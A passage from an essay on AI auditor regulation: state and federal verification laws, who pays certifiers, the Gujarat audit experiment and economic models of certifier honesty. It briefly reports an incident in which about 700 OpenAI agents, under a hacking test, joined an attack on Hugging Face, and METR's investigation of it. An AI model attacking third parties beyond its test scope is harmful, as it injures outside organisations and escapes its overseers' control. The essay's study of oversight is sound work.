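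Registration is easier to obtain than designation as an IVO. An auditor pays an annual fee, gives the agency information about itself and displays its registration number in advertisements. It may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. Members of the public can report misconduct. After an investigation, the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. From 2029, removal would bar a firm from covered audits, whereas an auditor that lost its IVO designation could keep operating without the title.

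Legislators weakened one safeguard before the law was enacted. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within twelve months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous twelve months. The enacted law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the company a few days later, although the general rule against compromising interests might still prohibit an arrangement made in advance.

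Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the board investigates. This avoids duplicate supervision, but it means a body that specialises in financial accounts judges complaints about AI audits.

California has created these rules before creating a general requirement to have an audit. Legislators had removed audit requirements from two 2025 laws, SB 53 on frontier AI and SB 243 on companion chatbots. Business groups opposing AB 1405 called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors needed professional standards first. The Assembly committee concluded that the lack of a framework for auditors, more than a lack of interest in audits, had kept requirements from passing.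 A future legislature will find it easier to require audits once qualified auditors exist, and registered auditors will have a commercial reason to lobby for that requirement.

### Illinois, New York and Connecticut

Illinois has done the reverse and required audits before deciding who may perform them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Assembly committee describes the bill, SB 315, as requiring any large-model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has not, and how it should improve. State officials can see the full report,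 and the developer must publish a summary.

Under the Illinois law, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI. The law mainly requires developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and carry it out, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak plan might still pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. A developer could probably meet Illinois's audit requirement by hiring a verifier that California had designated, and California's criteria would then influence audits that California does not require.

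New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is closer to California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the version she signed did not require them to hire an outside auditor.

Connecticut has come closest to creating a regulatory market, though participation is voluntary. Its 2026 AI law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and the consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to verify them. Certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study of the same model.

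### Federal bills and company proposals

None of these states lets a verifier stop the release of a frontier model. The federal and company proposals of 2026 go further in some respects. In June, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed IVO for continuing checks and twice-yearly audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would issue the licences.

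In July the two introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says an under secretary would license and oversee the IVOs, whose audits would be annual. The duties on very large developers would start at $5 billion in revenue, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary, *HR9925*. Trahan later revised the bill again. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the new version would set no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in force. The bill had not become law by early December.

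Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals around the time of the June draft. Fathom compares both with the draft in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* and judges OpenAI's plan the weakest. Fathom has an interest in the comparison because it has spent two years promoting IVOs.

| Plan | Who picks the verifier | Who sets the standard | Can a bad finding block release? | Who can remove a verifier |
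|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, from a licensed group | Congress sets a general goal; CAISI approves each verifier's methods | Not automatically; attorneys general can go to court | CAISI's director |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer, from a licensed group | Congress sets a general goal; verifiers develop the methods | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | The under secretary who issues licences |
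| Anthropic | Developer, from qualified evaluators | CAISI sets safety outcomes | Yes, through the government | Undecided; the government would explore licensing |
| OpenAI | Developer | CAISI sets the audit method only | No; the government's role is advisory | No licence for the government to revoke |

In all four plans, the developer picks its own verifier. The federal bills restrict the choice to licensed firms, and Anthropic proposes safeguards against developers seeking out lenient evaluators. Anthropic also suggests public or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any single developer.

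### A standard that leaves the hard judgement open

Unlike California's law, the June draft defines what verifiers should look for. A developer's safeguards must be good enough that the "anticipated benefits" of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons assistance, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

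Applying this definition requires numbers that nobody has. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. Another verifier following the same definition might put the chance at 20%, which makes the expected damage $200 billion, and should object. A developer that can choose between them would prefer the first, and it can also improve its chances of passing by predicting larger benefits.

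Congress would describe the required outcome in words and leave most of the decision to the verifier. CAISI could reduce the differences between verifiers, because it would examine each applicant's methods and write minimum requirements for audits. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have even less guidance. For example, it could specify how auditors measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, but not how much ability is too much.

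The plans also differ over what a verifier examines. Fathom compares an IVO's work to a crash test and believes the June draft requires such testing of models. The draft gives verifiers access to a developer's systems, but it defines an audit as a review of the developer's legal compliance, safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, likewise describes verifiers assessing whether a developer's framework would reduce catastrophic risk if followed. A careful verifier would want to test the model before answering that question, but one that charges less might only read the framework and interview the staff.

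### From a bad finding to a blocked release

Under the June draft, a verifier that finds serious problems reports them to CAISI and recommends corrections. If it concludes that a developer's violation of the audit rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has seven days to tell the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who have opted in. They can ask a court for an injunction and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

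The injunction may be too weak to stop a dangerous release, although Fathom presents it as a way to do so while giving the developer a fair hearing. It would enforce the developer's duties under the audit rules, which are mainly to hire a verifier, give it access, file reports and keep records. The developer must report what it has done about the verifier's recommendations, "if any", but the draft does not directly order it to follow them. A developer that met these duties but did not follow the recommendations could apparently still release the model.

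There are two ways around this. CAISI could write regulations that make some corrections compulsory, and attorneys general could act under another section if the developer had broken its own published safety framework. Both depend on documents that have yet to be written, and the developer writes the safety framework.

The July bill is more direct and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million. But the secretary would need to learn of the danger in time, and an annual audit might come months too late.

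Anthropic's plan would give a verifier's finding far more influence than the other plans would, though officials would make the final decision. In a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly committee quotes, chief executive Dario Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test the most capable models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. Amodei compares this to aviation regulation.

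### Removing a verifier, and persuading one to start

The June draft is stricter with bad verifiers than California's law is. CAISI's director would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk mitigation, that its methods had become obsolete, or that it was no longer independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on these decisions. The director would not have to prove dishonesty, which matters because an honest verifier using outdated tests can do as much damage as a corrupt one.

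OpenAI's plan has no equivalent. The developer can dismiss an auditor that does poor work, but it is the party least likely to complain about one that misses problems. Anthropic would have evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its main conclusions. Outsiders could then notice a careless evaluator, but without a licensing system they could not remove it.

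A strict licence is of little use if nobody applies for it. Under the June draft, developers would have to start hiring IVOs within a year of enactment, and the scheme would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. A new firm could therefore count on about two years of legally required work, from a handful of customers. Hadfield and Clark want licensing to attract investors who will pay for better testing tools, but few would build a laboratory on those terms. An expiry date lets Congress correct a bad design, but this one would probably favour large accounting and consulting firms that can enter the market cheaply and leave it again.

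### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump published the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed it, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord calls on frontier developers to build internal controls over dangerous capabilities, put a dedicated team in charge of those controls and appoint an external auditor to verify that they work. An independent committee of the company's board would read the auditor's reports and oversee any repairs.

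The board committee is a useful addition, because managers can easily ignore an auditor that criticises them and reports only to them. But as Desai objected, the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor. The committee's report could come from a specialist that spent months attacking the models, or from an accounting firm that checked whether the right employees had signed the forms.

The signatories' representatives will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so the companies will also help define what their auditors look for. If an auditor reports that the controls have failed, the company's board decides what to do. Amodei signed the accord less than four months after arguing that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The accord doesn't give the government that power, or the power to dismiss a bad auditor.

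## Who chooses and pays the certifier

Most American plans let developers choose the firms that assess them, and developers will normally pay those firms too. Even under California's ban on fees that depend on the result, a verifier that reports problems can lose the client, and the developer doesn't have to explain why it changed firms.

### When honesty pays

A certifier that cared only about money would stay honest as long as

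p × L > G

where p is the chance that somebody exposes a false certificate, L is the future income the certifier would then lose, and G is what it gains by pleasing the client. The gain is mainly the client's future fees, plus any business that a reputation for leniency attracts. Most certifiers also have professional pride, but the condition shows how heavily a payment system has to rely on it.

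Suppose two certifiers each earn $20 million a year after costs, one from four clients and the other from 400. Both expect a satisfied client to stay for another five years. Either certifier would lose a client by giving it an honest but unfavorable report, and would lose all its clients if it were caught issuing a false certificate.

| | Firm with 4 clients | Firm with 400 clients |
|---|---|---|
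| Yearly income from each client | $5 million | $50,000 |
| G: one client's fees over five years | $25 million | $250,000 |
| L: all clients' fees over five years | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of exposure needed for honesty | Above 25% | Above 0.25% |

When all clients pay the same, a certifier does better by being honest only if its chance of being caught lying is greater than one divided by its number of clients. If a regulator repeated one in five of the certifiers' tests and always recognised a false result, the firm with four clients would still do better by lying, though the firm with 400 would not. A certifier that specialises in frontier developers will be more like the smaller firm, and its false certificates may go undiscovered for years.

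Having many clients doesn't guarantee that a certifier will be honest. An employee who manages one big account may lose a bonus or a job if that client leaves, no matter how much the firm would lose from a scandal. Credit rating agencies had thousands of clients before 2008, but a few banks brought them most of the mortgage deals they rated.

Regulators can deter dishonest certification by checking certifiers more often or punishing dishonesty more severely. They can also reduce what a certifier gains from pleasing the client by changing who chooses the certifier and who pays it.

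### Standard & Poor's changes customers

Rating agencies once sold their corporate bond ratings to investors in books. Investors who had not bought the books could get the ratings from those who had, according to the magazine Financial History (2015). Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, often for rating the same bond. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy or in the bonds themselves should have affected both agencies' ratings, so the comparison largely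 rules out those explanations.

S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where it or the issuer had more at stake. In an earlier summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. That lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

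These results show that S&P's ratings rose, but not that the higher ratings were wrong. Moody's might have been too generous and S&P became too generous as well, or S&P might have been too harsh and corrected itself. Defaults are a better test of whether ratings are accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies predicted defaults more accurately and in a more timely way after they began charging issuers, compared with agencies that charged investors. This suggests that the higher ratings reflected better information.

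An issuer that pays for a rating has a reason to cooperate with the agency, and the fee can fund more analysis, but the agency also has a reason to keep the issuer happy. Both effects may have influenced ratings. The same could be true of AI certification. A developer might share information with a certifier it hired that it would withhold from one it didn't hire. A reform that stops developers from paying certifiers could therefore also reduce cooperation, unless the law gives certifiers a right to the information.

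### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants that might pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the board, that changed how auditors were hired and paid.

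Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped at least some of the measurements and invented the numbers. They did this even though the board could strike off auditors that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

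The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 under the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
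- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported only 7% of plants as above the limit, when 59% were. They reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, where a reading would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

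Under the new rules, the share of readings that auditors falsely passed fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors still skewed their results. They placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

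The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits made the board's threats more credible, but which plants responded depended on how the board applied its penalties.

### Which part of the treatment worked?

The experiment changed every term in the honesty condition. Random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could gain by pleasing a plant. Repeat readings made exposure more likely, and a fee above the market rate gave auditors more to lose if the board struck them off. All the treated plants got the whole package, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much random assignment or repeat readings would have achieved without the other.

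There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the checks. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants was falling until the bonus began in 2010, when it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other plants. The bonus probably caused the jump, but the researchers did not introduce it at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old rules also became more accurate once the colleges had checked one of their plants, which suggests that fear of being checked had an effect of its own.

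Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors, or from giving firms more money regardless of how they behaved.

Duflo and colleagues think the measures depend on one another. If no one repeats an auditor's readings, a plant can bribe the auditor whatever the official fee is. If auditors aren't assigned to plants, they still profit from a reputation for leniency, even if inspectors occasionally check their work. And assigning auditors achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

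They also warn that the results may not apply in other industries. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms, and its regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Frontier AI has far fewer auditors and far fewer companies to audit, and most American plans give officials no comparable power. Checking an AI test is easier in one respect, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day while a saved copy of a model stays the same. A second team can therefore repeat the test on exactly what the first team examined. Repeating the test cannot settle a question of judgement, such as whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, because two honest teams might disagree.

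### Who pays AI evaluators now

Commercial certifiers such as Schellman charge the companies they certify. The evaluators who study frontier models most closely have a wider mix of funding, and some refuse fees.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, gets its money mainly from foundations and individual donors. It also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months.

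METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out any donation made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The earlier limit would have let people with a personal stake in the companies supply almost half of METR's budget.

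Other groups do accept company money. The research group Epoch AI names xAI and Anthropic among its clients on its *Support us* page. Its work for xAI was on model evaluations in 2025, and its work for Anthropic was a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024. Publishing the list lets readers allow for the conflict of interest but does not remove it. Developers also pay outsiders to build tests. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that Anthropic was offering to fund new evaluations and, if a pilot succeeded, either to expand the work or to sign a letter of intent to buy the result. A group that hopes to sell its test to a developer has some reason not to build one that the developer's models will fail.

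Owning shares in AI companies creates a conflict of interest that rules on fees and donations don't cover. Developers pay employees partly in shares, and evaluators recruit from the same small group of people. If an evaluator's employee still owns $2 million of shares in a former employer, and a damaging report would cut the share price by 5%, writing that report costs the employee $100,000. The employee could sell the shares, but that can be hard if the company is private. The employee could instead work only on other companies' models, but then the evaluator would have to assess that developer without the person who knows it best.

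Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all such financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. METR has committed to disclosing in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It followed that policy in summer 2026, when it investigated an incident at OpenAI.

### $400,000 of free credits

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR examine what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days in all.

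METR took no payment, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' work, and they spent the credits on other AI agents that did much of the reading. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A related model might share the attackers' blind spots, regardless of who paid for it.

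The credits were worth less than 1% of what donors had recently promised METR, so it could probably have bought them instead of accepting them as a gift. It would still have depended on OpenAI to hand over the transcripts and to raise the normal limits on how fast a customer can use OpenAI's models.

METR said in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies. Its investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. It deserves credit for the admission, since few auditors describe the pressure they were under.

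METR had no fee at stake, but it feared that it and other investigators might not be invited to investigate in the future. Even an evaluator with no selfish motive can feel this pressure, because going easy on one company may seem justified if it helps investigators learn about the next incident. Banning fees does not remove this pressure if the developer still chooses whether to have an investigation and who conducts it.

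### Five remedies and the problems they create

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. Most proposals to separate certifiers from the companies they judge change either who pays the certifier or who chooses it, and each creates a new problem.

In a levy-funded pool, every developer pays into a fund, and the fund pays the certifiers, so no certifier bills the company it judges. But the certifiers then depend mainly on whoever runs the fund, who can cut the budget of one that causes trouble. The companies that contribute most will also expect some say over how the fund spends the money.

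Random assignment takes the choice of certifier away from the developer, so the developer cannot reward a lenient one with more work. It also cannot reward a good one, and Hadfield and Clark are counting on that reward to encourage better testing methods. If assignments depend on luck alone, a certifier that spends $10 million on a better laboratory gets no more work than one that doesn't. The organisers could give more assignments to certifiers whose results others can reproduce, much as Gujarat paid accurate auditors more. Random assignment also needs enough certifiers to choose from, because if only three can test for biological weapons risks, a developer can try to win favour with all three.

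A fixed fee stops certifiers from undercutting one another until nobody can afford to do the work. But somebody has to set the fee and update it as the work changes. One investigation in 2026 used $400,000 of computing, which a fee based on staff time would not have covered. A flat fee also pays the same for one week of work as for three months, so it rewards certifiers for doing as little as possible unless somebody checks the results.

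Under rotation, a certifier must give up a client after a set number of years. This limits how much it can earn from that client by being lenient, and its successor may discover what it missed. But Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and was still corrupt, because the plant also chose the next auditor, and an auditor known for leniency could move on to another plant. Rotation would also remove a team that had spent two years learning how a developer trains and monitors its models, just as the team was becoming most useful. When Congress was rewriting the rules for company auditors in 2002, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

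The buyers who rely on certificates could pay for them instead, as investors once paid for ratings. Some evidence suggests that this makes certifiers stricter. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake.

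However, some buyers would again avoid paying. Suppose 200 hospitals could split the cost of a $1 million test of Halden's medical assistant, at $5,000 each. Any hospital can wait for the others to pay and then ask them for the result. If only 50 pay, each owes $20,000, and some of those will drop out too. The certifier could show its findings only to the hospitals that pay, but patients and regulators need them as well.

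Buyers don't always want accurate ratings or certificates either. Banks that could hold less capital against AAA bonds gained from generous ratings, and a hospital that has already installed Halden's assistant may not welcome a report that the assistant is unsafe. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate them to win business, but disputes that ending issuer payment would make ratings accurate. The think tank PPI goes further, arguing that issuer-paid ratings are less biased than the alternatives despite the conflict of interest. Insurers have more reason than other buyers to want accurate certification, because they lose money when a certified system fails.

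### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these remedies in a proposed federal body. The body would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Those developers would still pay for their audits but would no longer choose their auditors.

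Suppose ten developers join and each needs two audits a year, at $3 million an audit. The 20 audits would cost $60 million. If the clearinghouse follows Gujarat and has a second firm repeat one audit in five, the repeats would add $12 million. Accreditation and staff might cost another $8 million, bringing the total to $80 million a year. Six accredited firms would share the 20 main audits, doing three or four each. A new firm could get work on the same terms as a famous one, which is one of the proposal's aims.

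The clearinghouse has to decide how much each developer pays. If fees were equal, each developer would pay $8 million, and a start-up with $40 million in revenue would lose a fifth of it. If fees were proportional to revenue, a company with 40% of the group's revenue would pay $32 million, although its own audits and its share of the repeats cost only about $7 million. Since the scheme is voluntary, that company could leave, and the clearinghouse would be short about $25 million.

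The developer could no longer dismiss its auditor but could still threaten to leave the clearinghouse. A clearinghouse with ten contributors, one of which supplies 40% of its income, is in much the same position as the certifier with four clients. It might hesitate to accredit the toughest auditors, or to publish a report that would drive its largest contributor away.

Congress could prevent this by making the fee compulsory. If it won't, developers could pay for several years in advance, so that leaving in anger would save them nothing for a while. As a partial precedent, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree in 2008 to require payment upfront. Governments could also buy AI only from developers that take part, which would make leaving expensive.

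Even if the clearinghouse is protected from developers, politicians could still influence it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and partly for that reason it wants the government to oversee private auditors. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and the officials who assign auditors could send the harshest one to a company that had displeased the president.

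A public draw would make that harder, but only if the officials don't control which firms enter it. Of the six accredited firms, two might lack the right expertise for a particular audit, and another might employ somebody who recently worked for the developer. That would leave three, and an official who can stretch the definition of a conflict of interest could reduce them to one. The clearinghouse would therefore need to publish its rules for excluding firms before each draw, and its reasons for every exclusion afterwards.

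## One certifier or many

A clearinghouse could spread its audits over six firms, or a government could give all the work to one body. With only one certifier, a developer can't switch to a more lenient one, but it also has nowhere else to go if that certifier is vague, slow or expensive. Economists have modelled both the danger of developers shopping for leniency and the danger of a monopoly, and have reached opposite conclusions about whether one certifier or several would be better.

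### A certifier that reveals nothing

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) asked how much a profit-seeking monopoly certifier would tell buyers. He found that, under certain conditions, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose a product's quality is what an informed buyer would pay for it, and that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sellers know the quality of their own products and have no use for them except to sell them. Buyers know only the spread, so without a certifier they pay the average, 0.5, for every product.

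A certifier now offers to certify any product for a fee just under 0.5 and to publish only the fact of certification. The minimal standard in this example is zero, which every product meets. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, a seller without a certificate gets nothing, so every seller buys one. Certified products are then of average quality and sell for 0.5. Buyers have learned nothing and pay what they paid before, while the certifier keeps almost everything the sellers used to earn.

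Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, give a general formula for the most such a certifier can earn, which is the average difference between a product's value to the buyer and what the seller could get without a certificate. Here that is 0.5 minus 0. The certifier would earn much less by publishing each product's exact quality for a flat fee. For the same spread of quality, Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, finds that the best flat fee would be 0.25 if testing cost nothing. Only the better half of sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn 0.125 per product.

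The result holds only if the certifier sees quality perfectly and never lies, and sellers have no other way to prove their quality. It also depends heavily on buyers assuming the worst about uncertified products. If buyers thought these products were average, nobody would pay for the certificate. But a law against selling uncertified AI systems would have the same effect as buyers' pessimism, because a developer could earn nothing from an uncertified system whatever buyers thought of it.

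This example also treats quality as fixed, whereas developers can make their systems safer. They have little reason to pay for that if every system gets the same certificate. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) makes this point, and adds that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing, so it would stay honest but be useless.

Pollrich and Strausz also found that a monopolist allowed to charge more for better results could publish everything and still earn the full 0.5. With a flat fee, it has to blur the results to earn as much. California forbids fees that depend on the result because they encourage inflated verdicts, a real problem that this model leaves out. A government that bans such fees should also prescribe what the certifier publishes, so that the certifier can't blur the results.

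Real certifiers often publish little. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper, reports that certifiers issuing pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the actual figures. Simple labels are also easier for shoppers to read, so certifiers may have a reason other than profit to use them.

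A rival can break the monopolist's scheme by offering to publish exact quality for a fee of 0.05. The seller of a product worth 0.9 would then keep 0.85 instead of almost nothing. As the best sellers leave, the average quality of products with the vague certificate falls, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to leave too. Once the vague certifier has gone, every seller whose product is worth more than 0.1 pays for the exact certificate. Lizzeri concluded that competition can lead to full disclosure.

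### The price of resisting a bribe

Strausz's model also lets the certifier lie. A new producer arrives in each period, and the certifier can offer it a top certificate in return for a bribe. Buyers discover a product's true quality after using it, and once they catch the certifier lying they never trust it again.

If an honest certificate costs p, an uncertified product also sells for p in this model, because buyers expect uncertified products to be poor but not worthless. A false top certificate raises the price to 1, so a bad producer will pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least that much. With no testing costs, no discounting of future income and bribes paid in cash, the condition gives these results:

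| Fee | Honest profit per product | Largest bribe | Future products needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 21.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.85 | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.70 | 5.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.60 | 7.5 |

If a rival drives the fee down to 0.05, certification becomes cheap but bribery becomes much more tempting. A monopolist seeking profit would charge 0.25, and the fee that best protects honesty is slightly higher. Sharing the market also makes honesty harder. At a fee of 0.25, a sole certifier needs to expect six more products to stay honest, while three certifiers with equal shares need eighteen between them. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, and that price competition will tend to leave one certifier, charging the lowest fee at which buyers can still trust it.

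He infers from this that barring auditors from selling consultancy could make them easier to corrupt, because it reduces the future income they would lose in a scandal. But selling consultancy to a client under audit also gives the auditor more to gain by pleasing that client.

Strausz's model fits AI badly in two ways. First, buyers may never learn that a certified AI system could have helped somebody build a weapon. Second, the monopolist in the model fears losing its customers because they can stop buying certificates. But if the law requires a certificate and only one body can issue it, developers must keep paying that body even after a scandal. A legal monopoly therefore needs a government that is able and willing to replace the certifier, and the shortage of notified bodies for medical devices shows how hard that can be.

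### Three tries at a pass

Strausz also assumes that each producer uses only one certifier. If a developer can try several and publish only the result it likes best, certification is unreliable even if every certifier is honest.

Suppose three certifiers each wrongly pass an unsafe system 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three reject it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. A developer that is allowed to try all three therefore gets a pass for an unsafe system 27% of the time. With five certifiers the figure is 41%.

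The damage to buyers depends on how many systems are unsafe to begin with. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems are unsafe and each certifier also wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If every developer gets one try, about 3% of certified systems are unsafe. If developers keep trying until they pass or run out of certifiers, about 6% are.

A duty to disclose every engagement would let buyers see the failures behind a pass:

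| Results the developer must disclose | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Pass from the first certifier | 3% |
| One failure, then a pass | 20% |
| Two failures, then a pass | 69% |

If a system fails one certification and then passes another, the two results cancel out, and buyers should be as confident in its safety as they were before. If it fails twice and then passes, they should be less confident. Developers can still get a second opinion when they think a certifier was wrong, but they can no longer hide the first result.

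The duty to disclose an audit would have to begin when the certifier signs a contract or gets access to the system. Otherwise a developer could cancel an audit just before an unfavourable verdict and truthfully say that no certifier had failed its system. Certifiers should also report their engagements, so that officials can compare the two lists. Even complete disclosure will not expose a developer that goes straight to the most lenient certifier and passes the first time. To detect this, buyers need each certifier's record, including how often it passes systems that later fail or that other certifiers reject.

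AI developers disclose much less than this. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' safety reports sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them and sometimes omit their methods. They call for standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

Corporate bond issuers face a different obstacle to shopping for a favorable rating. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company cannot suppress a rating it dislikes. The agencies can do this because companies publish their accounts. Issuers of mortgage securities could avoid a rating they disliked by withholding the information the agencies needed. AI evaluators can test a public model uninvited, but they need the developer's cooperation to examine its training or an unreleased version.

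### What happened when Fitch grew

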